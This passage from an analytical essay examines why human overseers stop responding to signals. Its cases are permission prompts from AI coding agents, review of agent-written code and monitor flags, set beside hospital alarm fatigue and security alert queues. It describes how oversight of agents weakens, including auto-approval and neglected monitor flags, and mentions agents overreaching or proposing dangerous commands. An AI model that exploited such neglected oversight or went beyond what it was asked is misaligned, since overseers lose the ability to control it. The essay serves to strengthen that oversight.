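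The fall in the refusal rate from 17% to 5% is steep, but it accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. If the early rate had held throughout, about 179 testers would have refused instead of 143. It is more important to explain why 83% of testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session.

Some testers may not have recognised the danger. The automated classifier blocked 800 of the 910 commands that testers approved, so the text usually contained enough evidence of danger, but a person can only use that evidence if they know what the command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands and not their effects. A request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Anthropic calls the participants "paid developers" in a chart caption and "professional testers" elsewhere,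 and does not break down the results by experience.

Skill matters in a similar task. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Even the advanced group left 43% unfixed, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

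The testers also had little to lose. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. People in a test environment have the same reason to pay less attention.

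However, people do not always review requests more carefully when the stakes are higher. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, 65 of whom worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. These 65 reported approving requests without close review more often than the others did for six of seven types of action. Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, about 70% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

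Testers may also have been habituated before the session began, for example by clicking through thousands of prompts at work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% said they approved by default. Misses caused by this earlier habituation would count as early misses in the experiment, so habituation could be responsible for far more than 4% of the misses.

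Finally, people overlook rare targets more often than common ones, even when searching is their only task. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. One dangerous command among dozens of safe ones is also a rare target.

A follow-up experiment could distinguish between some of these explanations. After the session, the vendor could show each tester the same command on its own and ask whether it was safe. Testers who called it dangerous but had approved it earlier knew enough to recognize the danger but did not use that knowledge. The vendor could also put the command in the first prompt for some testers, which would measure how they respond before the session's other prompts can influence them.

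People catch far more in other settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

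Several differences could explain why these participants did so much better than the 1,053 testers. There were only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. Results also varied widely by action: 88% of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. A detection rate therefore applies only to the planted cases used to measure it, and an operator cannot assume that 13.6% or 59.6% would hold for another channel.

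### People who no longer see the prompts

A planted prompt can test only people who still see prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some of these rules are narrow, but 5% of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter can run almost anything.

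These users lower the channel's overall protection. Suppose dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, and people who see them refuse 13.6%. If a quarter of sessions show no prompts, users stop only about 10% of dangerous commands, and the allow-rules reduce this further. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of trouble with agents. User review played a part in 105, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval.

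Some people who turn off approval prompts still watch the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users grant more autonomy. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Looking only at how people respond to prompts would miss this oversight and make these users seem neglectful.

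Interrupting may still be a poor substitute for reading prompts as a way to stop dangerous commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such a command can also finish before anyone can interrupt it.

### Reviewers of agent-written code

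Code review leaves a longer record than permission prompts do. An agent submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to shared code, and a reviewer approves it, comments on it or asks for changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months. It compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

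| Measure | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The median time between an agent opening a pull request and a person reviewing it also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of a reviewer's record to 13.5 hours in the second. Between the two halves, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change.

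The reviewers may have stopped looking closely, or they may have learned that the agents' code deserved more trust. Yu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, habituation, mainly because comments fell by 22%. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments (a correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more while inspecting just as thoroughly.

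The same correlation would appear if the code improved and reviewers read it as carefully as before, which weakens this argument. Many review comments are about problems, so better code would get fewer comments and more approvals. Justified trust can also be a good reason to inspect less, because checks are less useful when errors are rarer.

The comparison with human-written code is more informative. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those written by people in the same projects. The agents' rate had risen to 41.7% by July, while the rate for people had fallen to 29.1% by June. Reviewers had clearly not become more lenient toward all code. But improvements in the agents would explain the divergence as well as habituation to their work would. Developers may also have given agents the easier tasks and kept the harder ones, which would push the two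 rates apart. The median size of the agents' pull requests stayed flat, but changes of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty.

Yu and colleagues also report that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the calendar date, which they take as evidence against a general improvement in the agents. But a person's review count rises over time, so the data can barely separate the effect of experience from that of the date. Experience can also improve the code itself, because a reviewer who gives the agent its tasks may learn to choose and describe them better.

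The study acknowledges that it has no measure of code quality, so it cannot settle the question. Counting how many approved changes later needed repair would help, but better code could offset the effect of more careless review. Planting known defects in some pull requests would hold quality constant and test the reviewers directly.

### Designing a planted-signal test

An operator who wants to know whether reviewers still respond can proceed as follows:

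1. Define the right response before the test starts. For a permission prompt, it might be to reject the command or question the agent about it. For a monitor's flag, it might be to escalate within an hour. Decide also how to count harmless signals that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted case and is useless.
2. Write cases at several levels of difficulty, and make sure that each is harmless if someone approves it. Show them first to alert colleagues who know it is a test. If they miss a case too, it measures skill more than attention.
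3. Insert the cases rarely, at random points, and make them look like real signals.
4. For each case, record what the reviewer did, how long it took, and how many signals they had already handled that day.
5. Repeat the test in a later period with the same mix of difficulty, and keep the results from the reviewers until both periods are over.

Airports have long run such tests. In *threat image projection*, software inserts an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. Searching for threats is a screener's whole job, and screeners learn at once when they have found a planted image. Under EU rules, many airports also retrain screeners with low scores. Developers who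 approve an agent's commands usually have other work to do, and they usually get neither this feedback nor retraining.

The airport also graded the difficulty of each threat image, using a method that operators can copy. It divided the number of times screeners missed the image by the number of times the system had shown it. The records covered a year, and the system showed each image about 376 times on average.

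Making the pictures realistic proved harder. When 51 screeners rated 600 of them, their ratings implied that 34% of planted images contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners may start to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Their scores would then stay high even if they could not find a real bomb.

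Testing people too often also distorts the results. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls in 250 trials, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 trials with known targets and feedback made the students better at finding the T in the ordinary trials. Later experiments suggested that the added targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly helped people find similar targets. Planted signals may therefore reduce neglect, but a measurement that uses many of them will overstate how well people perform in an ordinary week.

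Feedback and recent events can also make a test misleading. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may have contributed, but once an operator reveals the results of a first test, a second is not a fair comparison. Participants also fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people will be unusually alert to a case planted just after an incident.

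The mix of easy and hard cases matters as much. Suppose reviewers always catch 90% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. If 80% of the cases are easy in the first period and 20% are easy in the second, overall detection falls from 80% to 50%, even though reviewers are no less attentive.

How many cases a test needs depends on the size of the change it should detect. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the detection rates in the two periods and *p̄* their average. The number of planted signals needed in each period is about

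*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constants correspond to the usual error rates, a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none and a 20% chance of missing a change of the stated size.

| Detection, first period | Detection, second period | Planted signals per period |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 39 |
| 80% | 60% | 82 |
| 80% | 70% | 294 |
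| 17% | 5% | 106 |

If an operator plants one signal in every 200, each period needs about 7,800 signals to include 39 planted ones. A team can collect that many, but a single reviewer often can't. The formula also treats the planted signals as independent, and ten shown to one person provide less information about a team than one shown to each of ten people. It is easy to read too much into even a perfect result on a small test, because a reviewer who catches ten out of ten could still have a true detection rate as low as 74%.

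Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' output, but they also point out that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance and that managers can reuse the data to judge performance. They add that such measures are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people try to score well on it. Reporting results for the team instead of for individuals would reduce both problems, but the results would no longer show who needs a break or more training.

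### Passive signs and how they mislead

Between tests, an operator can check ordinary records, if they exist, for signs of neglect. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did. Signs in the records can help an operator decide when to run a planted-signal test, but each can change for reasons unrelated to neglect.

*Review time* is the most obvious measure. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that do not get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But the longer time includes repairing the defect, so it is partly a result of finding it. Better tools can also shorten reviews harmlessly. *Overseeing Agents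 Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that helped people find errors faster, with no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Logged review times can also include waiting. The rise from 3.9 to 13.5 hours among the code reviewers probably reflects a longer queue, and does not show how long anyone spent reading.

*Activity on the screen* can be a misleading sign of attention. In the tasks where participants fixed the silent defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% in the tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking. A monitor that treated an idle keyboard as inattention would have rated them as less attentive in the tasks where they fixed the defect. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two outcomes.

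*Comments and questions* become less frequent when reviewers stop looking, but also when the work improves. They are a more useful measure if the operator compares changes of similar difficulty, or checks whether reviewers still ask more questions about higher-stakes changes.

Confidence ratings are nearly useless for telling whether someone noticed a defect. Participants who missed a silent defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Asking how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. Among 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed another, the thoroughness rating averaged 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. However, the thoroughness rating was useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings. People may also answer less frankly if their employer is asking.

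*Runs of approvals* are stronger evidence of inattention when a careful reviewer would approve less often. Yu and colleagues recommend a second inspection after a long run. If an attentive user approves 97% of permission prompts, each independently, 22% of stretches of 50 prompts will contain no rejection, so a run of that length is weak evidence. In code review, where the approval rate was about 37% in the later half of the reviews, ten approvals in a row would occur by chance in only about one in 20,000 stretches of ten. Such a run is worth checking, although a careful reviewer might also approve ten similar small fixes from one agent.

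## Finding out why responses fell, with evidence from hospitals

A planted-signal test can show that people respond less than they used to, but not why, because an overloaded reviewer and a habituated one may miss the same signals. The best evidence for telling the causes apart comes from hospitals, where researchers have filmed nurses responding to thousands of alarms and matched the film to the monitors' records.

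### How many alarms need action

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 adults in intensive care in San Francisco. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Only 381,560 of these made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. The rest were silent messages on a screen, and including them raises the figure to about 1,250. Earlier studies counted only audible alarms, but Drew and colleagues included the messages because a nurse who notices one still has to decide whether to act.

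Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. Many true alarms needed no response either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Recent counts are also high. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) counted 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish emergency departments. About 86% were technical alarms, which sound when a monitor loses its signal, such as when an electrode comes loose. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less.

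Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, found that the share of alarms needing action ranged across studies from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care and from 20% to 36% on adult wards. Some of this variation comes from differences between patients, and some from differences in what researchers count.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, show how much the share of useful alarms depends on whether "useful" means accurate or requiring action. In a children's intensive care unit, 75.6% of alarms correctly described the patient's condition, but only 12.9% called for action. On a general ward at the same hospital, the figures were 38.9% and 1.0%.

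A definition can also make neglect impossible to find. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) call an alarm clinically relevant if a nurse entered the room within 90 seconds. An alarm that nurses ignored therefore never counts as relevant. Bonafide and colleagues avoid this problem by also counting alarms that staff should have acted on but missed or misread.

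### Response times after many alarms

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, for a total of 210 hours. When a potentially critical alarm went off with no clinician in the room, they timed how long a nurse took to enter or to look in through a door or window. They compared these times by how many non-actionable alarms that child's monitors had produced in the previous two hours. The "typical" times in the table come from a statistical model, and the last two columns give the raw times.

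| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Typical response, intensive care | Typical response, ward | Time to answer half of ward alarms | Time to answer three quarters of ward alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The typical response took three times as long in intensive care after 80 or more such alarms, and twice as long on the ward. But the raw ward times don't show a general slowdown. After 80 or more alarms, nurses answered half of the new ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the quietest condition, but the slowest quarter took almost an hour or longer. This looks more like nurses answering some alarms and leaving others than like a weaker response to all of them. But the noisiest ward condition included only 58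 alarms, so a few patients could have produced the pattern.

The study was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 needless alarms in two hours may also have more work to do, or may know that the child keeps kicking off the sensor. The nurses also knew about the cameras, and four of the 36 said they had responded faster because of them.

Paine and colleagues found only one other study that compared alarm load with response time. In that study, on an adult ward, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. They found no association between response time and the number of false alarms. This fits overload better than habituation, because every alarm, true or false, adds to a nurse's work, whereas false alarms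 should have mattered most if nurses had become habituated.

The Swedish emergency departments show a similar pattern. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a less severe one. When there were ten more alarms an hour, staff took about two seconds longer to confirm the less severe alarms and less than a tenth of a second longer to confirm the severe ones. This is consistent with overloaded staff sensibly putting severe alarms first. But the equipment may explain part of the gap between 11 and 132 seconds, because less severe alarms stop by themselves if the patient recovers, while someone has to switch off a severe one. Johansson and colleagues also could not tell which alarms were true.

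Bonafide later led a larger study at the same hospital, filming 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action. This time the researchers could adjust for other differences. They found that several factors affected response time, but the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not.

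| Faster responses | Slower responses | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse has one patient: 3.5 min | More than two patients: 10.6 min | Overload, or sicker patients getting their own nurse |
| Under a year's experience: 4.4 min | A year or more: 8.8 min | Habituation over years, or better judgement about what can wait |
| An earlier alarm needed intervention: 5.5 min | None did: 10.7 min | Discounting that follows the evidence |
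| No family in the room: 6.3 min | Family present: 11.7 min | Discounting, because relatives can call for help |
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 min | Other alarms: 10.4 min | Discounting by stakes, or habituation to common alarms |

The later result suggests that differences between patients or nurses explain at least part of the earlier association. It does not rule out habituation built up over years, since two more hours of noise may make little difference to someone who has heard alarms for a decade. The slower responses of experienced nurses could reflect such habituation, but they could equally reflect having learned which alarms matter.

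### Which alarms nurses answer

If nurses select alarms well, they should quickly answer the ones that need action. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, a summary of the later film study, reports that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under one minute on average. It concludes that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important.

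This evidence is weaker than it looks, both because there were at most 50 such alarms and because a fast response can itself make an alarm count as actionable. If a child's oxygen level dips and a nurse arrives 40 seconds later and clears the airway, reviewers will label the alarm actionable. If the nurse arrives after ten minutes and the child has already recovered, reviewers may label the same alarm non-actionable. They can still mark it as one that should have led to action, but only if the film shows that the child needed help.

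The fast response to lethal-rhythm alarms is also ambiguous. In the 2015 study, only five of 2,445 clinical alarms were of this kind, and all five were false. If such alarms are usually false, nurses who rush to them are not choosing the alarms most likely to be true. Their choice may still be sensible, because a patient could die if the alarm is true. But habituation would produce the same behaviour, since nurses hear this alarm too rarely to get used to it.

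Comparing the same kind of alarm across different patients separates these explanations better. Joshi and colleagues used cameras to record ten infants in private rooms in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit, taking a picture every five seconds for about 2,400 hours. If no nurse was in the room when a critical alarm began, one entered within 90 seconds 26% of the time. The odds of a response were 47% higher for slow-heartbeat alarms than for low-oxygen alarms, and 65% lower for ventilator alarms than for low-oxygen alarms. Each additional 20 seconds that an alarm lasted raised the odds by 15%.

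Nurses apparently also responded to how likely an infant was to deteriorate, and not simply to how often they had heard that infant's alarms. Joshi and colleagues estimated how far each infant's odds of a response differed from the typical level, after accounting for the type and length of the alarm. The infant with the most recorded alarms (1,573), who had chronic lung disease, had odds of 0.08 times the typical level. But the infant with the second most (1,284) had odds of 1.70 times that level, and the infant with the fewest (75) had odds of 0.62 times that level. Three infants who developed acute illnesses such as sepsis had the highest odds, between 2.66 and 3.25 times the typical level.

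Ten infants are too few to settle the matter, and the model did not include the nurses' workload or experience. The 26% figure also exaggerates neglect. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less, so many had stopped before anyone could reach the room. In a questionnaire, nurses said they first looked at their handheld devices and considered the infant's history, so a nurse who stayed away may have assessed the alarm rather than ignored it.

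### Overload and repetition in prescribing alerts

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for why doctors neglect warnings from their computer systems. One was cognitive overload, from too much work, too much complexity or too many uninformative alerts. The other was desensitization, a decline in response to the same alert over time. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records included about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

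Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit accepted reminders at a 30% lower rate. The rate was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no difference. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate had little room to fall.

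Ancker and colleagues conclude that their results support overload, specifically a high share of uninformative alerts combined with complex work. This is broader than a lack of time. The measures closest to time pressure, patients and visits per year, showed no effect. But they were poor measures of it, because someone who works twice as many days sees twice as many patients without necessarily being busier on any one day. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, 91% more for each additional drug alert, which suggests that overload of any kind was not the cause. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor explains this result, such as patients who take many medicines.

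Clinicians could also be justified in discounting repeats. If a patient has already refused a vaccine, the doctor has good reason to dismiss the next reminder about it. Clinicians overrode repeats of a reminder 87.9% of the time if they had overridden it the first time, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. Cause and effect may even be reversed, because an ignored reminder is likely to appear again. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then see more repeats and more reminders per visit, even if neither affected how they responded.

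To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one of them, a reminder about flu vaccination for people over 65. The researchers think this happened because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. They found no sign of desensitization to the other five.

This is evidence that clinicians did not habituate to each new reminder separately, but they may still have habituated to the whole channel. They typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year. If they had already stopped reading reminders in general, the acceptance rate for a new one would have started low and had little room to fall. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy exposure could have hidden an effect. They also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial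 fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation may not explain that decline, because doctors may have approached the most suitable patients first.

### What nurses say about themselves

Surveys are cheaper than filming, but they measure reported fatigue rather than responses to alarms. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, Ali and Alharbi (2024) gave 216 nurses in Makkah, Saudi Arabia, an alarm fatigue questionnaire scored from 0 to 52. Nurses who said that fewer than 30% of their alarms were non-actionable averaged 27.6, while those who put the share above 70% averaged 35.4. The nurses reported both their fatigue and the share of non-actionable alarms, so those who were fed up with alarms may have given higher estimates of that share.

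The fatigue scores did not differ significantly by years of experience or by the number of patients per nurse, although both factors were associated with large differences in response time in the Philadelphia film study. A German survey of 70 intensive care nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. The sample was small, but the result does not support the idea that more exposure to alarms leads to higher scores. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue.

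People who ignore a channel completely may not find it tiring. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one participant said that staff did not rely on their record system's alerts because they were ineffective, "so there's no fatigue involved there". An operator who relied on a fatigue questionnaire could mistake an ignored channel for a healthy one.

Interviews give a better idea of what people do when they do not respond. For *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 nurses and five nurse managers in Beijing. Most nurses said that how quickly they responded depended on the alarm's possible consequences. In *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*, by Lu, Kuo and colleagues (2024), a nurse in Taiwan described sometimes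 ignoring an alarm that rang too often and later resetting its limits. If it still went off, the nurse would suspect a real problem. These accounts describe informed selection, in which nurses still use an alarm's information to decide whether to act.

More worrying accounts appear in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 27 intensive care nurses in southwest China. One nurse had seen colleagues turn off blood pressure monitoring, after which the machine would stay silent "even if the blood pressure drops to 20". Another described a colleague who ignored an alarm right in front of him, as if he had neither seen nor heard it. The second account sounds like habituation or exhaustion. In the first, a nurse might turn off monitoring after reasonably judging that the patient is stable, but then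 the monitor can't alert the nurse if the patient gets worse. In the Makkah survey, 65.7% of nurses said that they muted or deactivated persistent alarms. The question did not distinguish between silencing one alarm and disabling all later ones, which is far more dangerous.

Informed selection therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the non-response that researchers have observed in hospitals. Nurses respond faster when a patient is at greater risk or has recently needed help, which habituation to a sound cannot easily explain. They also respond a little more slowly with every hour of a shift, according to the Philadelphia hospital's summary, even though patients do not become safer as the shift goes on. Tiredness, habituation and accumulated work could all contribute.

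### Deaths linked to alarms

Responding selectively to alarms can go wrong even when it is usually sensible. Zhu and colleagues report that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Of these, 80 were deaths (about 23 a year), 13 caused permanent loss of function and five led to longer care. They add that the true number of events may be up to ten times higher. The high proportion of deaths also suggests that hospitals reported few of the less serious cases.

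The count does not include alarms that staff ignored without harm, so it cannot show how dangerous it is to ignore one. "Alarm-related" also does not mean that someone heard an alarm and dismissed it. The Joint Commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor, but such a judgement can rest on weak evidence. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. But staff could have had no memory of the alarms either because they were too busy to notice them or because they had dismissed them without a second thought.

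### Diagnosing a fall in response

An operator can use similar comparisons to find out why people have stopped responding to a channel, such as flags from a monitor of AI agents. The operator should count only signals that the receiver could see and was responsible for, as Bonafide and colleagues did when they left out alarms that went off while a clinician was in the room. Someone who does not know how the receiver responded should decide which signals needed action. Otherwise, a fast response may influence the label, as it could in the filmed studies.

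1. **Compare by workload.** Look at how the same reviewers respond to the same type of flag when they have a lot of other work and when they have little. Measure the other work directly, because the number of flags reflects both workload and noise.
2. **Compare by repetition.** Check whether responses fall as a reviewer sees more flags of one type. Then separate cases where the earlier flags turned out to be true from cases where they were false. Someone who is discounting the flags should respond more after true ones, whereas habituation can continue even if some of them were true.
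3. **Compare by signal type.** Check whether responses follow the accuracy and stakes of each type, or how often it appears and what it looks like. The most useful comparison is between flags that look the same but concern cases with different risks, like the same alarm from a stable infant and a sick one.
4. **Compare before and after a break.** Two of the Beijing participants said that two or three days off helped them respond to alarms again, but days off relieve tiredness as well as habituation. Moving a reviewer to other work for a few days separates the two, because the reviewer gets a break from the flags but not from work.

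The comparisons need to hold other factors constant, or they can point to the wrong cause. Suppose reviewers respond to 60% of flags on quiet days and 30% on busy days, and earlier noise has no effect. Of 500 flags that arrive after little noise, 400 arrive on quiet days and the rest on busy days. Of another 500 that arrive after a lot of noise, 400 arrive on busy days and the rest on quiet days. Reviewers will respond to 54% of the flags after little noise and 36% after a lot. An operator who looked only at noise might blame habituation for the 18-point drop, when the cause was overload. The drop would disappear if the operator compared quiet days with quiet days and busy days with busy days.

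The table matches the likely results to causes and remedies.

| Pattern in the records | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Response rises when other work falls, whatever the noise | Overload | More reviewers, or fewer signals for each |
| Response falls with repetition, even after true signals, and recovers after time away from the channel | Habituation | Fewer repeats, rotation between tasks, or a new appearance for important signals |
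| Response follows the accuracy and stakes of each type, and a break changes little | Justified discounting | Improve or remove the weak types |
| Response stays low after a type has become more accurate | Learned irrelevance | Show reviewers the new results and have them check a sample |
| Response falls during a long watch, even a quiet one | Declining vigilance | Shorter watches and more breaks |
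| Response is low for one trusted agent, although flags about it are as accurate and as serious as flags about others | Over-trust | Show reviewers that agent's mistakes |

Choosing the wrong remedy can waste effort or make things worse. If reviewers are overloaded, a more striking design for the flags will not give them time to read them. Several hospitals have tried removing alarms, which should help with overload but may worsen declining vigilance.

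When the records fit more than one cause, the operator can run a small experiment with three randomly chosen groups of reviewers. For two weeks, the first group could have less other work, the second could keep its usual workload but take breaks from the channel, and the third could carry on as before. If only the first group responds more, overload is the likely cause. If only the second does, habituation or declining vigilance is more likely. If neither improves, the operator should examine whether the signals are worth checking and whether the reviewers know how accurate the signals are.

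## Checking whether neglect has spread to useful signals

Ignoring one poor type of signal can be sensible. In the earlier example of an agent monitor, a reviewer who checked only the 200 flags about deletions and ignored the other 4,885 had a net gain of 11,000 minutes. This neglect is selective, but it becomes channel-wide if the reviewer also stops checking the deletion flags. The overall response rate would barely change, because those flags are only 4% of the total.

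### What lets neglect spread

Whether people can stay selective depends partly on how quickly they can tell signals apart. With 11,000 minutes to gain and 5,085 flags to sort, sorting is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 2.2 minutes per flag. A reviewer can sort a flag in seconds if it is titled "file deletion outside project folder". If every flag is titled "suspicious activity" and the reviewer needs three minutes in the logs to identify its type, sorting takes 15,255 minutes and the reviewer is better off ignoring every flag. When signals look alike, even a reviewer who calculates perfectly may therefore ignore the whole channel. Habituation makes this more likely, because it carries over to signals that resemble the noise.

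People also miss useful signals that arrive in the same place as the noise. Someone who mutes an app or stops opening a queue misses everything in it, including signals that look nothing like the noise.

Neglect can also spread through habit. If approving any request takes the same click in the same corner of the screen, a practised user can click before reading the text. People also form an opinion of the sender, so reviewers who have seen a monitor go wrong on twenty web pages may doubt its report of a leaked password, even if it detects leaked passwords very well.

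Permission prompts have all of these features. They come from one agent, in one window and one format, and users approve them all with the same key. When users stop reading them, it is hard to know which feature to change.

### The alert queue in a security operations centre

A *security operations centre* is the team that watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks. Its detection tools compare network traffic and logs with rules, often called signatures, and raise an alert when they find a match. Other software collects alerts from many tools, combines related ones and puts them in a queue. Junior analysts work through the queue, close the harmless alerts and escalate the rest to more experienced colleagues.

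For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 from seven centres, most of them in Britain. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often reported attacks that had not happened, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". But *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automated alert triage, cites it as a rate that empirical studies report. Estimates in the survey varied widely. One respondent said that one in 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

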